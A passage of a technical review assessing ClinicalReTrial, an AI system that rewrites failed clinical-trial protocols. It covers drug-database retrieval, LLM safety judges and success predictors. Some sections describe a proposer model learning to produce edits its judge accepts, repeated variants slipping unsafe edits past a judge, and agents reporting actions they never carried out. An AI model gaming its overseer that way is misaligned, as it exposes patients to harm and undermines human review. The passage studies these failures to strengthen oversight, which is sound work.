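The search starts only if the model detects a gap in its knowledge, so a confident error may never trigger one. The date limit makes sense in tests on old trials, but in real use it could hide the newest safety warnings. Xing and colleagues describe the date limit only for abstracts, so in their tests the drug database may have contained facts that nobody knew when the trial began.

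### Three published decisions

The most convincing of the three decisions that Xing and colleagues publish involves a trial of labetalol for high blood pressure in pregnancy. The proposed edit would have removed or weakened an exclusion for people with persistent mild to moderate asthma. The query "labetalol toxicity" returned evidence of low blood pressure, a slow heartbeat and bronchospasm (a sudden narrowing of the airways). The Validator connected bronchospasm with asthma and kept the exclusion.

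This was the right decision. Labetalol blocks receptors that help keep the airways open, and its US label lists asthma as a contraindication. But an exact lookup in the label would have given the same answer, and the model may well have been able to give it without searching.

Another edit to the same trial would have allowed a diagnosis of high blood pressure from a single severe reading of at least 160/110 mmHg. Two abstracts supported repeated measurements, and the Validator rejected the edit because one reading could lead to a false diagnosis and unnecessary treatment. This is reasonable because pain or anxiety can briefly raise blood pressure. But severe high blood pressure in pregnancy can cause a stroke, so obstetric guidelines let doctors confirm it within minutes. A general rule to repeat measurements doesn't specify how long to wait, and requiring a second reading within about 15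 minutes might have been better than either version.

The decision on liraglutide, a diabetes drug, is harder to defend. The edit would have excluded patients with kidney function below 60. The one-word query "Diabetes" returned guidelines on managing the risk of heart disease. Some patients in the trial had suffered heart attacks. The Validator rejected the edit on the grounds that the kidney exclusion was too broad and did not fit the trial's main safety risks.

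None of this evidence shows that the trial was safe for people with weak kidneys. The query didn't include the drug or the kidneys. Kidney disease raises the risk of a heart attack, so the evidence on heart disease could equally support excluding these patients. The trial also gave some patients glimepiride, an older drug that is more likely to cause dangerously low blood sugar in people with weak kidneys, and the published reasoning leaves it out.

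The rejection may still have been correct. The body does not remove liraglutide mainly through the kidneys, and the drug's current label does not call for a lower dose in people with reduced kidney function. The trial had also failed on enrolment, which another exclusion would have made harder. But the trial began in 2006, years before liraglutide was approved, when doctors had much less experience with it. The Validator rejected a possibly protective restriction on largely irrelevant evidence, so the decision is a poor example of a safety check working, even if it was correct.

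In all three cases, the Validator kept the original protocol, so even a mistaken rejection would leave patients no worse off than before. A mistaken acceptance can expose them to a new danger, but Xing and colleagues publish no example of the retrieved evidence behind an acceptance. They do not show, for instance, what was retrieved for the edit that admitted newborns on QT-prolonging drugs, which the Validator probably accepted. They measured the value of several other components by removing them one at a time, but did not do this for retrieval.

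### Where a search can go wrong

The table lists six ways a database check can fail. Two of the examples involve citalopram, an antidepressant that can disturb the heart's rhythm at high doses.

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No entry | The database lists an experimental drug's structure but not its toxicity | Return "unknown", not "safe" |
| Outdated entry | A copy made in July 2011 lacks the FDA's August 2011 warning against citalopram doses above 40 mg a day | Refresh the copy and show its date |
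| Wrong passage | A search for one drug returns text about a similar one | Match the drug's name or code first |
| Right passage misread | The text warns of bronchospasm, but the model does not connect it with asthma | Test the model on cases with known answers |
| Dose or severity ignored | The screen applies the warning about citalopram above 40 mg to a trial that uses 10 mg | Record dose and severity separately |
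| Sources disagree | One database rates an interaction as major and another rates it as minor | Show both ratings to a pharmacologist |

### How often retrieval misses a contraindication

Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, tested retrieval with GPT-4o-mini, the model that ClinicalReTrial uses. Their system searched a Korean drug-safety database by similarity and keywords. They asked it 300 questions, 100 each about drugs in pregnancy, drugs for children, and pairs of drugs. Half the drugs or pairs in each group were contraindicated.

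| Subject | Accuracy without retrieval | Accuracy with retrieval | Contraindications missed with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 of 50 |
| Children | 50% | 92% | 6 of 50 |
| Pairs of drugs | 51% | 79% | 21 of 50 |

Retrieval greatly improved accuracy, but it also made the model miss more contraindications. Bang and colleagues report a second score, F1, that combines misses and false alarms. The scores without retrieval imply that the model called almost every drug contraindicated, including nearly all the safe ones, so it missed almost no contraindications but was useless as a guide.

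The 42% miss rate for pairs is especially worrying because Bang and colleagues drew the contraindicated examples from the database, so an exact lookup with the right drug codes should have found all 50. For 21 of them, the system found no supporting evidence and answered that the combination was safe. If one proposed combination in ten is contraindicated, a "safe" answer from a screen with this miss rate lowers the chance of a contraindication only from 10% to about 4.5%, even if the screen never gives a false alarm.

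The pregnancy questions also merged two grades of contraindication into one, so a good score doesn't show that the system can tell a strict ban from a warning that a doctor may sometimes override.

Retrieval does not always help on harder tasks. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested models on 40 patient histories they had written, which contained 91 prescribing errors, including wrong doses, contraindicated drugs and interactions. Retrieval improved every model except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose accuracy was 51% without it and 49% with it. Without retrieval, that model caught 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm. They suggest that models may not follow retrieved text that conflicts with their training, and that irrelevant passages may also interfere. They caution that the sample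 was small, and the two-point difference could easily be chance.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), experts judged 97.1% of GPT-4o's statements factual when the model cited a relevant passage, and a smaller share when it cited an irrelevant one. One way to retrieve more relevant passages is to prioritize text about the right drug. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) split 1,343 reports on drugs and the liver into 8,759 passages. Their search uses BioBERT similarity, prioritizes the named drug, and gives extra weight to certain sections of a report.

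The models in the studies by Bang and Ong date from 2024, and newer ones probably read passages more accurately. But even a model that reads every passage correctly can't use a database entry that the search fails to return.

### When databases disagree

Even when a screen finds the right entry in one database, another database may give a different answer. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) checked 130 prescriptions from a hospital in the United Arab Emirates, all for patients taking an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots. They searched three databases, Micromedex, Lexicomp and Drugs.com, which together flagged 1,143 pairs of interacting drugs.

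| Databases that flagged the pair | Number of pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only one | 799 | 69.9% |
| Two | 237 | 20.7% |
| All three | 107 | 9.4% |

Drugs.com flagged the most pairs, 598, but that was only about half the total. The three databases gave the same severity rating to only 39 of the 107 pairs they all flagged. For example, the anticoagulant apixaban and the painkiller diclofenac can cause bleeding when taken together. Micromedex rated this interaction major, Drugs.com rated it moderate, and Lexicomp rated it minor.

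Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of five different drug-drug interaction checkers*, found the same problem with antidepressants. They collected every interaction that five checkers listed for six common drugs, between 1,084 and 1,206 for each drug. Only 12 to 20% of these interactions appeared in all five checkers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, agreement ranged from 0.16 to 0.24. It was slightly higher, at 0.22 to 0.33, for interactions that at least one checker rated as severe.

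Neither study shows which database is right. A rare interaction might appear in only one database because its editors were thorough, or because they accepted weak evidence. Rejecting an edit whenever any database contains a warning would produce many false alarms. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which doctors ignored or overrode 49 to 96% of interaction alerts. Requiring all the databases to agree before rejecting an edit would discard most warnings, including some serious ones.

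Letting a language model settle the conflict is risky. *Contradictions in Context* (2025) tested five models on health documents that contradicted one another, and a score for how closely their answers matched reference answers fell by 18.2% on average. Much of the drop may reflect different wording, because the models seemed to keep the general meaning. But a screen's decision can depend on one detail, such as whether a drug is safe above or below a certain dose.

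### Why finding nothing means little for a new drug

In a study of herbal medicines in Vietnam, *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, researchers classed any product absent from all four of their databases as "not evaluable" and left it out of their interaction counts. This is a good way to handle missing entries, and a protocol screen could do the same and send the edit to a pharmacologist.

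A database search that found no contraindications for fialuridine, the antiviral drug that caused the fatal liver failures in 1993, would have been dangerously reassuring. The trial enrolled 15 people with hepatitis B for a planned six months of treatment. *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* (Peltz and Glenn) reports that the drug worked well against the virus in the first eight weeks, with very few side effects. By week 13, the researchers had stopped the trial because of severe complications.

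A screen that searched every record available before the trial would have found animal studies that missed the danger, although *Key Challenges and Opportunities Associated with the Use of In Vitro Models* reports that they used up to 1,000 times the human dose. *2′-Fluorinated nucleoside chemistry for new drug discovery* reports that 67 patients had taken the drug for two to four weeks without liver damage. By the formula used earlier for a screen with no misses, this gives a 95% upper bound of about 4.4% on the risk, but the bound covers only harm that appears during a short course. In the longer trial, 7 of 15 patients (47%) developed liver failure.

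Within six months of the earlier treatment, three patients had died of liver disease and one of pancreatitis. Researchers re-examined these deaths after the disaster and suspected delayed toxicity. Hepatitis B can itself cause fatal liver disease, so even a database that recorded the deaths might not have linked them to the drug.

A search for related drugs might have produced a weak warning. By 1990, doctors had linked long-term use of zidovudine, an HIV drug from the same broad chemical family as fialuridine, to damage in the mitochondria of muscle cells. Mitochondria supply cells with energy, and fialuridine damaged them in the liver. But no search could have shown that fialuridine would do this after two or three months, because nobody had yet given it to patients for that long.

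New experiments could have helped more. In later tests, fialuridine was more than 20 times as toxic to human liver cells as to rat liver cells. Peltz and Glenn also detected the toxicity in mice that carried human liver cells.

### Predicting interactions that nobody has recorded

Some AI models are designed to fill these gaps by predicting harm. *Multimodal AI predicts clinical outcomes of drug combinations from preclinical data* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes Madrigal, a model that estimates the side effects of drug pairs. It is trained on the drugs' chemical structures, the biological pathways they affect, and their effects on cells in the laboratory. It can therefore estimate the side effects of combining a new drug with another medicine before any patient has taken the two together.

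To test this, Huang and colleagues hid some drugs from Madrigal during training. In one of the hardest tests, the hidden drugs acted on largely different targets from the drugs in the training data. On data from DrugBank, Madrigal would rank a drug pair with a recorded side effect above a pair without it about 85% of the time. It also outperformed GPT-5.4, a general language model, in all 24 comparisons.

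The researchers then looked at past trials in which one of two drug combinations had caused significantly more of a particular side effect (low white-cell counts, anaemia, hair loss or low blood sugar). Madrigal gave that combination the higher risk score in 25 of 28 comparisons. This is good evidence that Madrigal can rank combinations by their risk of known kinds of harm, but the scores don't show how many patients in a new trial would be injured.

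Madrigal also inherits gaps from its training data. Its list of outcomes, derived from DrugBank, did not include the itching caused by one experimental liver drug or the raised blood fats caused by another, so the model may underestimate the risks of both drugs. It does not account for dose, severity or the time before harm appears. Huang and colleagues say it therefore cannot predict chronic organ damage, so it could miss harms such as fialuridine's delayed liver toxicity.

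Another model, TxGNN, predicts contraindications between drugs and diseases, which is closer to what a check on eligibility criteria needs. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* (Hazra and Anandaram, 2026) says that TxGNN's predictions still require pharmacological and clinical validation. If a protocol edit would remove an exclusion, a high predicted risk is a good reason to keep it until someone has investigated the risk. A low predicted risk is a much weaker reason to remove it, because the model may have had no data on the kind of harm the exclusion prevents.

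## Language models as judges of safety

ClinicalReTrial leaves a language model to decide whether an edit is safe, because the retrieved evidence does not settle the question. Such a judge can assess edits that no rule covers, but nobody can predict which unsafe edits it will accept, so its developers have to test it to find out.

### From an edit to a verdict

A language-model judge receives a prompt containing the original and edited text, instructions, and any evidence. For the blood-pressure tablet, the prompt might include the change in the kidney limit from 60 to 45, an instruction to reject edits that expose patients to foreseeable harm, and a passage on how the body clears the drug. The model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, calculating a probability for each possible next piece. Ordinary software then finds the word "accept" or "reject" in the answer and passes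 or blocks the edit.

Suppose the model gives "reject" a probability of 70% and "accept" 30% for its verdict. If the software always picks the more likely word, the edit is always rejected. If the software picks words at random in proportion to their probabilities, the edit is accepted 30% of the time.

The order in which a judge gives its analysis and verdict also matters, because a model that writes its analysis first can use it in the verdict. Das and colleagues instructed POET's judge to give its scores first and its justification last, so the justification could not have influenced the scores and may be only a plausible defence of them.

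### What judges catch and rules miss

A language model can recognise that "uses an inhaler most winters" suggests asthma, even if no rule lists that wording. It can also weigh context, for example by treating a kidney-function limit of 45 differently if the liver clears the drug. It may also spot a hazard that no rule covers. For example, stannsoporfin reacts to light, and the sponsor's redesign put every baby under phototherapy lamps. A language model might connect those two facts, which a check on doses and exclusions would miss.

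*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) provides the best direct comparison of judges and rules. The test used records of AI agents doing tasks in a simulated hospital system, such as looking up a potassium level and ordering a supplement. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies of 193 correct records, inserting one error into each copy. Six language models and a rule-based checker judged all the records.

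| Inserted error | Cases | Caught by rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Required laboratory test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 100% | 90% |
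| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

Together, the rules and the majority of judges caught 97% of the errors. This figure may overstate how well they would do in real use, because Ghafouri designed both the rules and the errors, and the tasks were short. Correct records were included only if they passed the checker, so the test could not show how often the rules raise false alarms.

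The judges' performance depended heavily on the information they were given. With only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not distinguish them from faulty ones. Access to the patient data the agent had retrieved helped greatly. Access to the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it reduced detection of misreported values by 18 percentage points. A protocol screen should therefore probably give the judge the evidence and withhold the proposer's arguments. ClinicalReTrial's Generator writes a rationale for each dose change, but Xing and colleagues do not say whether the Validator reads it.

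### What a judge gives up

A language model judge, unlike a fixed rule, may give a different answer when run again on the same input. When Ghafouri repeated a tenth of the judgments, 93.4% of the verdicts matched the originals.

Anyone can also check the reason for a rule's verdict, because the reason is the rule itself, whereas a judge's explanation may not support its verdict. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had passed a faulty record as safe, and nine of the explanations acknowledged that a reported value contradicted the patient's record. The judges' stated confidence was also unreliable. The prompt asked for the probability that the action was unsafe, but many judges gave a high number with a "safe" verdict.

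The third thing lost is a known limit on the checker's errors. A rule that compares doses will catch every tenfold overdose, as long as the software reads the dose correctly. MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma model with extra medical training, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses in the test. The general-purpose Gemma model of the same size caught all nine, so medical training does not guarantee a better judge. Gemma and the other four judges missed none of the 12 errors that Ghafouri's rules graded as most severe, but with only 12 cases, the upper bound on each judge's miss rate is still 22%.

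### How to measure a judge

To test a judge of protocol edits, developers first need a set of edits that several independent clinicians have labelled as safe or unsafe without seeing the judge's verdicts. They need several because experts disagree. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which agreement between clinicians was only 0.43, where 1 is perfect, and agreement between a panel of language models and the clinicians was 0.47. These results support using language models where a single clinician's opinion would be enough, but they also show that a single clinician's opinion is a weak standard.

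Physicians' safety labels also need checking. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) describes a physician who called 87.8% of answers unsafe in one set and 5.8% in another. The physician also gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of 90 answers. The researchers excluded that physician's labels for the first set.

With a labelled set, developers can measure three things:

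- **The miss rate at each level of severity.** Suppose 90 of 100 unsafe edits could cause a rash and ten could kill. A judge that catches every rash but only half the deadly edits has an overall miss rate of just 5%.
- **The share of safe edits that the judge rejects.** A judge that rejects everything misses nothing. Wrong rejections can also harm patients, since some edits add protection.
- **How often the verdict changes** when the same edit goes through again, including after the supplier updates the model.

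Developers rarely do all this. Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and Akhtar's team reviewed, 13 involved no human experts, and none tested whether judges distinguished minor errors from life-threatening ones or stayed stable over time.

Xing and colleagues report none of these measurements for ClinicalReTrial's Validator. Their ablation study removed the memory, the pool of reusable edits and the failure analysis one at a time, but never the Validator. Removing the Validator would not have shown its effect on safety anyway, because the study measured the gain in predicted success. That gain could well have risen without the Validator, because the system would have had more edits to choose from.

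One of Xing and colleagues' case studies shows why wrong rejections are hard to count. In the failed trial of the epilepsy drug brivaracetam, the sponsor had compared patients' results with a fixed figure from past trials. ClinicalReTrial proposed a control group within the trial and seizure counts as the outcome, much as the sponsor did in its successful redesign. Xing and colleagues write that these proposals "did not survive validation", but they don't give the reason.

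This may not have been the mistake it looks like. ClinicalReTrial's design still withdrew patients' other epilepsy medicines, so a placebo control group would have had no treatment for their seizures, unlike the placebo group in the sponsor's redesign. A clinician labelling the edit would need to see the whole protocol.

### Tests of newer models

ClinicalReTrial's Validator ran on GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, so its performance is a poor guide to what a current model could do. But tests published in 2026 do not show that newer models have solved the problem.

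*TAF-MED* (2026) tested how models respond to people who say they plan to treat themselves. Grok 4.3 gave at least one unsafe answer in 35.6% of three-turn conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 49.0%. Among conversations with a safe first answer, 24% with Grok and 39% with Claude later included an unsafe one. The test measured advice to patients rather than verdicts on trial edits, and stronger models than either now exist. Still, a safe first answer may be followed by an unsafe one when someone keeps asking.

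The same study used GPT-4o to grade the answers and compared its grades with those of two physicians. The grades matched on 94.3% of 1,200 answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-4o scored 0.98 for safe answers and 0.95 for unsafe ones, but only 0.58 for partly unsafe ones. The physicians also disagreed most often about partly unsafe answers. Many protocol edits are likely to be similarly borderline, such as admitting patients with weaker kidneys if they have extra blood tests.

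Other judges tend to reject safe answers. In the study that excluded a physician's labels, the main judge called 44% of 120 answers unsafe, while most of the physicians called only eight (6.7%) unsafe. The judge caught all eight but also flagged about 40% of the safe answers. Eight cases are too few to show that it rarely misses unsafe answers. A second judge, Anthropic's Sonnet, called some of the flagged answers safe, and the physicians agreed with Sonnet in all 46 of the disputed cases they could assess. Sonnet therefore raised fewer false alarms, but these cases don't show how often it misses unsafe answers, because the researchers chose them from the answers the first judge had flagged.

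Ghafouri's six judges were all fairly small models from 2025. None of these tests used one of the strongest models of 2026 to judge a change to a trial protocol.

### Reviewing real protocols and patient documents

In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) tested a task closer to the real one. They had GPT-4o review the statistical and pharmacology plans of 15 trials, whose documents had a median length of 178 pages. The model correctly identified the disease, treatment and comparison group in every trial, and the sample size in 14.

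Some of GPT-4o's mistakes would matter in a safety review. For one trial, it reported that researchers would measure the drug's peak level in the blood, but the protocol included no blood samples after the dose. A reviewer who relied on that summary would think the trial had a safeguard it lacked. For another trial, it relied on an outdated version of the statistical plan. Shin and colleagues had no access to protocols that regulators had initially refused, so their study can't show whether the model would have caught a dangerous protocol.

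*LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* (Pakull, Bender and colleagues, 2026) shows how an automatic score can improve while safety gets worse. The researchers used language models to turn cancer specialists' treatment recommendations into documents that patients could understand. Adding expert-written examples to the prompt made the output of all eight models more similar to experts' own documents. Oncologists then checked 25 cases from the best-scoring model. They found critical errors, meaning errors that could harm a patient, in five documents written without examples and ten written with them.

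Much of the increase came from copying from the example, and in some cases the model recommended a drug from the example to a patient who should not have received it. The study covered only one model in detail and the difference was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens. The automatic scores also measured similarity of wording and meaning, not a judge's opinion. But in the team's earlier work, a language-model judge had done little better and could not reliably distinguish safe simplifications from factual errors.

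### When one model proposes and judges

ClinicalReTrial's Generator and Validator share a model, so the same errors that cause the Validator to miss unsafe edits also determine which unsafe edits the Generator proposes. The danger is therefore greater than one would estimate from the Validator's ordinary miss rate.

Suppose the kidneys clear 60 of 100 drugs, and the model used as both Generator and judge correctly identifies 50 of these but misclassifies the other ten. A developer tests the judge with one unsafe kidney edit for each of the 60 drugs, and it misses ten, or 17%. In use, however, the Generator relaxes the kidney limit only for drugs that the model classifies as not cleared by the kidneys. These are the 40 drugs that the kidneys don't clear and the ten it misclassifies. The edits for those ten drugs are unsafe, and the judge misses all of them because it makes the same mistakes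 as the Generator.

Real systems are unlikely to be this bad, because the Generator will sometimes propose edits that the judge has reason to doubt. Developers should still test a judge on unsafe edits written by its own proposer as well as by people.

Evidence that models favour their own work is mixed. GPT-4o gave its own protocol reviews 95% for clinical interpretability, while Grok gave the same reviews 53.3%. In POET, GPT-4.1 tended to score criteria it had written more strictly than the clinicians did. Ghafouri found no favouritism towards agents from the judge's own model family after accounting for the type of error. But Ghafouri had inserted those errors. They didn't come from the agents' false beliefs, so the test could not reveal blind spots that agent and judge shared.

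### Repeated attempts

The risk from repeated attempts grows quickly with their number. If a judge misses 5% of unsafe edits and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 unsafe variants passes is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The errors may not be independent. The judge may accept or reject all 20 variants together, depending on whether it is wrong or right about the drug itself. The chance that at least one gets through would then stay at 5%, but if one did, all 20 would. Repeated attempts raise the chance of acceptance most when the judge is close to undecided. An unchanged edit with a 30% chance of acceptance on each run has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five runs.

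ClinicalReTrial has a partial defence. If the Validator rejects every variant of a strategy, the Analyzer drops that strategy in later rounds, but one accepted variant can keep the strategy in use. A stricter system would record rejected ideas as well as rejected wordings. If the judge had rejected admitting newborns on QT-prolonging drugs, for example, the system would send any later version of that idea to a clinician.

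### What the proposer learns from verdicts

Telling the Generator which edits the judge rejected can make its next proposals safer. Suppose the judge rejects a kidney limit of 45 for the blood-pressure tablet. The Generator might then halve the dose for the new patients and add weekly blood tests, which reduces the risk. Or it might add the phrase "at the investigator's discretion", which sounds careful but changes little. If the judge accepts both changes, the Generator gets the same feedback for each.

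ClinicalReTrial's feedback makes it harder for its Generator to learn the right lesson. The prompt template reserves the label "bad" for edits that the Validator rejected. But in the published example for eligibility criteria, the "bad" edit shortens a waiting period from six months to three, and the reason given is that the wait is "still a barrier", which is an objection about enrolment, not safety. A Generator that learns from this example will loosen the criterion further. The dose example has a similar problem: it bans one schedule because of an arithmetic mistake.

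Developers can check whether the proposer's edits are getting safer by asking clinicians to label a sample from each round and keeping those labels out of the feedback. For example, the judge's acceptance rate might rise from 60% to 90% over five rounds. If the share of edits that clinicians consider safe rises with it, the edits are getting safer. If that share stays at 60%, the proposer has learned only to produce edits that the judge accepts. Xing and colleagues report how predicted success changes over five rounds, but not how the judge's acceptance rate or the share clinicians consider safe changes.

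### Ways to strengthen the screen

One remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Li and colleagues recommend this for healthcare generally. For riskier uses, they suggest a panel drawn from several families, adding members until new ones stop reducing the overlap in errors. The benefit may be modest. Ghafouri scored six judges by the share of faulty records they flagged minus the share of correct records they flagged. The best judge scored 0.81, and all six together scored only about 0.85 because they tended to miss the same errors.

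Adding fixed rules had a larger effect in that experiment, raising detection from 87% to 97%. In a protocol screen, the rules should run first and the judge should not be able to overrule them. Code can reject an edit that raises the dose above the sponsor's maximum or deletes a required blood test, which leaves the judge mainly with questions that need interpretation. If a rule is too crude to justify rejecting an edit, it can send the edit to a clinician.

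The judge also needs the option to abstain from accepting or rejecting an edit and refer it to a clinician. Suppose 100 of 1,000 edits are unsafe and the judge would wrongly accept ten of them. If it refers 150 edits, including seven of those ten, only three unsafe edits pass without human review, and clinicians read 150 edits instead of 1,000. The judge's stated confidence is a poor basis for referral, because stated confidence was very unreliable in Ghafouri's judges. Better triggers are disagreement between repeated runs or between different models, a drug with no entry in the database, and any loosening of an exclusion that protects patients.

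Referral can still miss errors that every model makes with confidence. To find them, clinicians can review a random sample of the edits that the screen accepted. If they review 100 and find none unsafe, the upper bound on the share of accepted edits that are unsafe is about 3%, provided that the clinicians don't make the same errors as the models.

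## Predicted trial success and patient safety

ClinicalReTrial combines the edits that pass its Safety Validator into complete protocols and ranks them by predicted success alone. A higher rank doesn't guarantee less harm to patients, because a trial can succeed while injuring many of them, and a trial that stops early to protect them counts as a failure.

### What counts as success

Developers train a success predictor on past trials, each with a description and a label for its result. Datasets define success differently, so the meaning of the predictor's score depends on the labels used in training.

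In *HINT*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2022) count a trial as a success if it met its primary endpoint, the main result the researchers chose in advance. For a blood-pressure drug, this might be the share of patients whose systolic pressure falls below 140 mmHg. A team at IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data, labelled 57% of the 17,538 trials as successes. *PyTrial* (2023), which describes a software toolkit for trial research, contrasts these labels with those in another dataset, which record only whether a trial terminated.

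ClinicalReTrial's predictors were trained on data from *TrialBench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024). When sponsors stop a trial early, they can give a reason on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry. Chen and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort these reasons into poor enrolment, lack of effect, harm to participants, and everything else. They excluded the last group, which includes trials that lost their funding, because business decisions are hard to predict from a protocol. The successful trials come from a public part of TrialTrove, a commercial database that records which trials passed. Xing and colleagues describe these as trials that ran to completion without major breaches of the protocol.

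None of these labels measures how many patients were harmed. If 2% of patients in one trial suffer serious side effects and 20% do in another, the two trials get the same label as long as both finish and pass.

### How a protocol gets its score

ClinicalReTrial converts each protocol into 6,173 numbers. The language model BioBERT produces 768 numbers for each of six pieces of text: the study design, dose, treatment, disease, inclusion criteria and exclusion criteria. A second network produces 768 for the drug's molecular structure, and a third produces 768 for the disease's diagnostic code. The last 29 represent simple facts such as age limits. LightGBM, a program that adds up the results of many small decision trees, combines all of these into one probability.

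The system loses some information about the exclusion criteria when it combines them. BioBERT encodes each exclusion separately as 768 numbers, and the system keeps only the highest value in each position. Suppose there were only two positions, and the exclusions for heart disease, asthma and kidney disease were encoded as (0.9, 0.1), (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.6). The combined code would be (0.9, 0.8) with or without the kidney exclusion, so deleting that exclusion could not change the predicted success. With 768 positions, a deletion will rarely leave the code unchanged, but the change may reflect only part of what the criterion excluded.

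Xing and colleagues trained three predictors, each on successful trials and one type of failed trial. If a trial failed because too few patients enrolled, the system uses the enrolment predictor to score redesigns of that trial. That predictor's training data contain no trials that stopped because of harm.

Besides choosing the protocol with the highest score, the system calculates a reward for each edit to decide which ones to reuse:

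reward = (mean score of protocols with the edit) − (mean score of protocols without it)

Suppose the system considers two edits to the trial of the blood-pressure tablet. One lowers the minimum kidney function from 60 to 45 mL per minute, and the other raises the maximum age from 70 to 80.

| Protocol | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 |
| Lower kidney limit | 0.56 |
| Higher age limit | 0.52 |
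| Both edits | 0.58 |

The kidney edit's reward is the mean of 0.56 and 0.58 minus the mean of 0.50 and 0.52, or 0.06. The age edit's reward is 0.55 − 0.53, or 0.02. The system selects the protocol with both edits, which admits 80-year-olds with weak kidneys, but the calculation does not include how the tablet would affect them.

Rewards can also be misleading when the system hasn't tried every combination. If there are 1,000 or more, it uses beam search, which builds only on the eight highest-scoring combinations at each step. Suppose the search skipped the protocol with only the age edit. The age edit's reward would then be 0.58 − 0.53, or 0.05, more than twice as high as before, because the system tried it only alongside the more successful kidney edit.

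### Results on 60 failed trials

Xing and colleagues tested ClinicalReTrial on 20 trials of each failure type. They then rescored the redesigns with HINT, a predictor built by Fu and colleagues that ClinicalReTrial had not used during redesign.

| Reason for failure | Reached the success cutoff | Mean score before | Mean score after | Gain | Gain according to HINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor enrolment | 13 of 20 | 0.506 | 0.609 | 0.103 | 0.106 |
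| Harm to patients | 5 of 20 | 0.790 | 0.851 | 0.061 | 0.017 |
| No effect | 16 of 20 | 0.820 | 0.878 | 0.058 | 0.081 |
| All trials | 34 of 60 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

On average, predicted success rose by 0.074, or 7.4 percentage points. Each predictor has its own cutoff above which a trial counts as a likely success, and only a quarter of the trials that had failed on safety reached the relevant cutoff. Xing and colleagues suggest that a drug's toxicity limits what a redesign can achieve, which seems right.

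When the researchers asked GPT-4o for redesigns without the rest of the system, the average gain was only 0.027. Removing ClinicalReTrial's memory, its pool of reusable edits or its failure analysis also reduced the gain, to between 0.049 and 0.053. These comparisons are good evidence that the full system is better at raising the score, but they can't show that its protocols are better for patients, because nobody has run the redesigned trials.

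### How well the safety predictor works

The safety predictor has a ROC-AUC of 0.656, where guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful trial higher than a randomly chosen trial that failed on safety, so it ranks about one pair in three the wrong way round.

Xing and colleagues put more weight on another measure, PR-AUC, and cite values above 0.75 as evidence that their predictors are reliable. PR-AUC summarizes what share of the trials a predictor labels as successes actually succeeded, over a range of cutoffs. A predictor that guesses at random has a PR-AUC of roughly the share of successes in the data. The safety comparison has 9,939 successes and 1,384 safety failures, so guessing would score about 0.88.

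| Predictor | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | PR-AUC from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 0.676 | 0.754 | 0.58 |
| Safety | 0.656 | 0.925 | 0.88 |
| Efficacy | 0.746 | 0.914 | 0.82 |

Guessing would therefore score above 0.75 on both safety and efficacy. The safety predictor's score of 0.925 is better than guessing, but by much less than it may appear.

Xing and colleagues also report a "fail detection" score of 0.695 for safety, apparently the share of safety failures that the predictor flags. It probably flags many successful trials too. If the scores of successes and failures follow bell curves with the same spread, a predictor with a ROC-AUC of 0.656 that flags 70% of failures will also flag nearly half of the successes.

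The safety predictor gave little warning about the 20 trials in the safety group, all of which had stopped because they harmed patients. Before any redesign, their average predicted success was 0.79. This was lower than the 0.88 share of successes in the data, so the predictor did rate them as riskier than average, but someone who saw only a score of 0.79 would probably expect the trial to go well. After the redesign, the average was 0.851, still below 0.88.

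### The check with HINT

HINT's scores rose for all three types of failure, and its gain for enrolment closely matched the original gain. This makes it less likely that ClinicalReTrial had merely exploited quirks of LightGBM. But the gain for safety shrank from 0.061 to 0.017.

Xing and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a ceiling effect and to the difficulty of fixing a toxic drug by changing its trial. The failed safety trials already averaged 0.862 on HINT, so their average could rise by at most 0.138 before reaching the maximum of 1. But the ceiling explains only part of the difference, because the redesigns achieved 12% of that possible increase, compared with 29% of the possible 0.21 increase on ClinicalReTrial's own predictor.

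HINT also predicts safety failures poorly. In Xing and colleagues' tests, its ROC-AUC for safety failures was 0.513, barely better than chance (0.5). It did only slightly better on enrolment (0.534) and efficacy (0.559). Using HINT as a second check therefore gives only weak evidence that a trial is safe or unsafe.

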